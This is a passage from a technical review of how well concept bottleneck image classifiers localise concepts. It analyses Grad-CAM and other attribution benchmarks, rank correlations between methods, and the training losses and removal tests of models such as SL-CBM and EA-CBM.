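| CUB | 95–96% (minimal: 72%) | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 | About 0.12 for a whole bird |
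| PartImageNet | 98–99% | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.07 |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% (minimal: 77%) | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.05 |

On Pascal-Part, the Grad-CAM and input × gradient maps scored little better than an even map. The PartImageNet scores look better, but a map that marked the whole object would beat all of them. If the annotated parts make up the whole object, their shares of that map add up to 1. PartImageNet divides 11 kinds of object into 40 parts, so the average share would be 11/40, or about 0.28, compared with the best score in the table of 0.23.

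The higher scores on CUB may not mean the maps find the right parts. CUB marks body parts with single points, and the region sizes Alshami and colleagues list for it are the sizes of whole birds. If they also used whole-bird outlines for the scores, a "yellow beak" map that fell on the tail would get a perfect score.

High concept accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from a typical picture. A Pascal-Part training picture usually shows about 8 of the 89 concepts, and a PartImageNet picture about 3 of the 40. If accuracy is the share of labels predicted correctly, a model that always answered "absent" would score about 91% on the first dataset and 92% on the second. Except for the minimal model on Pascal-Part, the models compared here beat that baseline, but by less than an accuracy of 96 to 99% suggests.

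The benchmark also measures whether a concept's maps mark similar-looking things in different pictures. It averages the features that another network, DINOv2, assigns to the marked pixels, then compares these averages between pictures that share the concept. The mean cosine similarity was 0.46 to 0.52 on CUB, 0.42 to 0.45 on PartImageNet and 0.34 to 0.40 on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the maps are fairly consistent but too broad, often marking the whole object. This is plausible, but the numbers are hard to judge without knowing the score for a map that marks the whole picture evenly.

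### Which model localises best?

The three attribution methods agree that localisation is weak, but they disagree about which model is best. The CUB scores were:

| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| Concept embedding | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.288 |
| Minimal | 0.260 | 0.525 | 0.293 |
| Autoregressive | 0.376 | 0.646 | 0.271 |
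| Stochastic, amortised | 0.371 | 0.684 | 0.293 |
| Stochastic, global | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.258 |

Grad-CAM puts the concept embedding model first and the minimal model last. With input × gradient, the minimal model shares first place. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two such rankings agree. For six models it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 35

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Alshami and colleagues report these correlations:

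| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and input × gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, these numbers are very noisy. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of six items has a standard deviation of 0.45 and is 0.54 or more about 15% of the time. A correlation must be about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the 0.94 on Pascal-Part is that high. That agreement is partly built in, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by another map.

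The correlations also depend heavily on the minimal model. Without it, both correlations of −0.03 on CUB rise to 0.70, while the 0.54 falls to 0.20. On Pascal-Part, −0.37 and −0.26 rise to 0.10 and 0.30. Much of the apparent disagreement between methods therefore comes from this model, whose concept accuracy was also far below the others' on these two datasets. The negative correlations are not good evidence that the methods rank models in opposite orders. But they mean that the benchmark gives little support to claims that one of these models localises better than another, unless those claims name the attribution method.

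Choosing the method with the highest scores would not solve the problem, because Guided Grad-CAM scored highest on all three datasets but its maps barely changed in the weight-randomisation tests. Photographs of birds often have a sharp subject and a blurred background, so a map that traces edges would fall mostly on the bird regardless of what the model had learned. *Score-CAM* left guided backpropagation out of its comparison for a similar reason, describing it as more like an edge detector.

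A test without maps could help decide which ranking to trust. Alshami and colleagues also ran the six models on the SUB pictures, in which one attribute of a bird has been changed. The models detected the new attribute in 28 to 34% of pictures and no longer detected the old one in 50 to 61%. Ranking the models by how often they detected the new attribute gives a correlation of 0.71 with the input × gradient ranking, 0.31 with the Grad-CAM ranking and 0.14 with the Guided Grad-CAM ranking. This is only weak evidence for input × gradient, because the minimal model's detection rate had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between training runs, which makes its place in the ranking largely due to chance.

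The choice of method also affects conclusions beyond localisation. Alshami and colleagues combine several measures into an "intervention risk", which is meant to indicate how unreliable a model will be when a user corrects its concepts by hand:

risk = leakage + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

Leakage is the extra information about the label in the concept scores, and purity measures how uniquely each predicted concept matches one true concept. On CUB, the minimal model's risk is 0.14 higher than the concept embedding model's when Grad-CAM is used to score localisation, and slightly lower when input × gradient is used. The paper acknowledges that the formula is a heuristic and reports its parts separately.

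### Training a model to produce better maps

If ordinary training produces poor maps, one remedy is to reward good ones during training. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) did this for class maps by adding a loss that compares each map with the box around the object. An "Energy loss", which rewards attribution inside the box, gave the best scores in the energy pointing game. An L₁ loss, which also pushes the map to fill the box, did best on overlap (IoU). Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles, so a high score partly shows that the training worked as designed.

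Improving a model's pointing accuracy need not take many marked pictures. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird concept to a body part and trains the centre of attention for that part to match its marked position. With positions marked in well under 1% of the training pictures, the model reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it had when all of them were marked. Its accuracy on species hardly changed with the number of marked positions, which suggests that learning to name species does little to teach a model where to look.

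Some models don't need human annotations of where concepts appear. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, draw a red circle at each point of a grid over the picture and use CLIP to measure how well each concept's name matches the circled picture. They then train a layer to reproduce these scores as concept maps, and average each map to get the concept score. The circle directs CLIP's attention to one place, but CLIP still processes the whole picture, so the target map can contain evidence from elsewhere, as well as any CLIP errors.

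SL-CBM is another model that needs no region masks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, produce a map for each concept with a learned filter, then combine the maps with a summary of the whole picture to get the concept scores. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The class loss penalises wrong labels.
- The concept loss penalises differences between the predicted and labelled concepts.
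- The entropy loss is low when each position in the picture belongs clearly to one concept.
- The contrastive loss, which is optional and switched off by default, pulls together the concept scores of similar pictures.

The entropy loss has the most influence on the maps. Suppose "beak" and "wing" are the only concepts. The entropy at a position is 0.69 if both score the same there, but 0.09 if "beak" scores 4 and "wing" scores 0. The loss therefore discourages overlapping maps, but it doesn't require the "beak" map to fall on the beak, and it would be just as low if the two maps swapped places.

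Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals with outlines for attributes such as "horn" and "tail". They conclude that it localises better than its rivals, but the evidence is mixed. Its concept maps overlapped the outlines by 16.2%, slightly less than the 17.1% of a rival called CSS. SL-CBM did better on "compact" overlap, the shared area divided by the area of the map alone (44.6% against 39.3%).

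Compact overlap favours small maps. If a region covers 100 pixels and a map marks 20 of them and nothing else, its ordinary overlap is 20% but its compact overlap is 100%. SL-CBM's results would make sense if its maps were smaller than CSS's but no better at covering the whole part. The comparison also used SL-CBM's own maps but Grad-CAM maps for the other models, so some of the difference may come from the attribution method.

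Yan and colleagues later got the opposite result. They trained SL-CBM on CUB and found that a 90 × 90 window around the map's peak contained the named part only 24.3% of the time, against 56.2% for a sequentially trained bottleneck. But they mapped SL-CBM with Grad-CAM instead of using its own maps, so anyone comparing the two papers would again have to work out whether the model or the mapping method caused the difference.

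### The Evidence-Aligned model

Yan and colleagues released their own model, the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model (EA-CBM), in November 2026. It learns directly from region annotations, and its map splits the concept score exactly over a grid of cells. Besides the usual concept and class losses, training uses three losses for the annotated regions, two of which concern the map.

The matching loss averages the hidden features r inside the region and compares them with the learned filter w of every concept:

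matching loss = −log[exp(cos(r, w_c)/0.12) / Σ_d exp(cos(r, w_d)/0.12)]

Here c is the correct concept, d runs over the concepts with known labels, and cos is the cosine similarity. If there are only two concepts, with similarities of 0.50 for the correct one and 0.38 for the other, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training lowers the loss by making the beak's features resemble the "yellow beak" filter more than the "grey leg" filter.

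That filter could still respond elsewhere in the picture. The grounding loss therefore pushes the cell values e up inside the region and down outside it:

grounding loss = ½[average inside of softplus(−e/0.2) + average outside of softplus(e/0.2)]

The function softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is near zero for very negative u and grows steadily for positive u. A map with the value 0.4 inside the region and −0.4 outside has a loss of 0.13, while a map with 0.4 everywhere has a loss of 1.13. Because the formula averages the inside and the outside separately, a small beak counts as much as the large area around it.

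The third loss is about the score. It uses the comparison described earlier for the lampshade, with other annotated parts of the same object or shifted copies of the target region as controls. If Δₜ and Δ꜀ are the changes in the concept score for the target and a control, the loss is

perturbation loss = softplus(0.25 − (Δ꜀ − Δₜ)) + ½ softplus(0.25 + Δₜ) + ½ smoothL1(Δ꜀)

The first term rewards a larger fall in score for the target than for the control, and the second rewards a fall for the target. The last term grows with the size of Δ꜀ in either direction, which stops the model from widening the gap by raising the score when a control is spoiled. If spoiling the beak lowers the "yellow beak" score by 2 and spoiling a control lowers it by 0.1, the total is 0.26. If both lower it by 2, the total is 1.66.

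With all three losses, the window around the peak hit the named part in 83 to 99.9% of cases on six datasets. On CUB it did so in 98.4% of cases, compared with 56.2% for the best of 12 other models. Most of those models were trained without region annotations, so a large gap is unsurprising, and the window is large enough that a near miss can count as a hit. Masks for only 200 CUB training pictures raised the hit rate from 17.8% to 81.7%.

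Better maps came with only slightly better concept predictions. Mean average precision measures how well a concept's score ranks pictures that show the concept above those that do not. On CUB, it was 32.1% for EA-CBM and 31.6% for the best competing method. A filter that responded to beaks of any colour would produce a perfectly placed map for "yellow beak", but it would not help tell yellow beaks from black ones.

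### Does the score depend on the region?

A well-placed map is weaker evidence when training has rewarded the model for producing it. The "white tail" score in the earlier example came 90% from the head and 10% from the tail, so a correct map had a localisation score of only 0.1. A transformer can raise the localisation score to 1 by copying the head evidence into the tail's cell and computing the concept score from that cell alone. Covering the tail still lowers the concept score by only 0.1, while covering the head lowers it by 0.9.

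The patch network in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* cannot do this, because each of its cells receives information from only a small patch of the photograph. Its training also did not reward it for placing concepts correctly. A model like EA-CBM has neither safeguard, so the concept score needs a separate test.

Yan and colleagues covered the target region with the average colour of the rest of the picture, whereas training used blur and noise. They also covered at most two control regions of about the same size on the same object. They measured each drop in the concept score in standard deviations of that score over the test pictures. Each dataset provided between 469 and 2,788 picture-concept pairs.

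With all three region losses, covering the target lowered the score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Without the perturbation loss, the fall was only 0.10 to 0.84. Covering a control region lowered the score by at most 0.21 on average in either case. The results for CUB separate the effects of the losses most clearly. The last column gives the share of cases in which covering the target lowered the score more than covering the controls did:

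| Region losses used in training | Window hits the named part | Target lowers the score more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The matching and grounding losses moved almost every peak to the right place but hardly changed how often the score depended more on that place than on the controls. With the perturbation loss alone, the score usually depended on the named part even though the map peaked elsewhere, presumably because the network used the part and stored the result in other cells. Ranking these four models by their maps would put the one trained with the matching and grounding losses far above the one trained with only the perturbation loss, although the latter depends on the right evidence much more often.

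The effect was smaller on some other datasets. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, adding the perturbation loss to the other two losses increased the average fall by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 9.5 on CUB. Each result comes from a single training run.

The removal test can also produce conflicting rankings. Among the four models compared, EA-CBM had the highest share of cases in which the target mattered more than the controls, and this held on all six datasets. Another measure divides the average extra fall for the target by the average size of the control change. By this ratio, PGCM, a prototype model that also learns from region masks, did better than EA-CBM on three of the six datasets. On photographs of buildings, for example, PGCM scored 15.2 and EA-CBM scored 7.7. The ratio can be large because the target matters a lot or because the controls matter very little,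 so the separate falls are more informative.

The perturbation loss also makes the removal test somewhat less independent of training than it looks. The loss trains the model to lower its score when the named region is damaged, and the test damages the same kind of region with a different fill. A model could pass by responding to damage on the beak, even if its score depended little on the beak's colour. Replacing a yellow beak with an intact black one, as the SUB pictures do for many attributes, would test the role of colour more directly.
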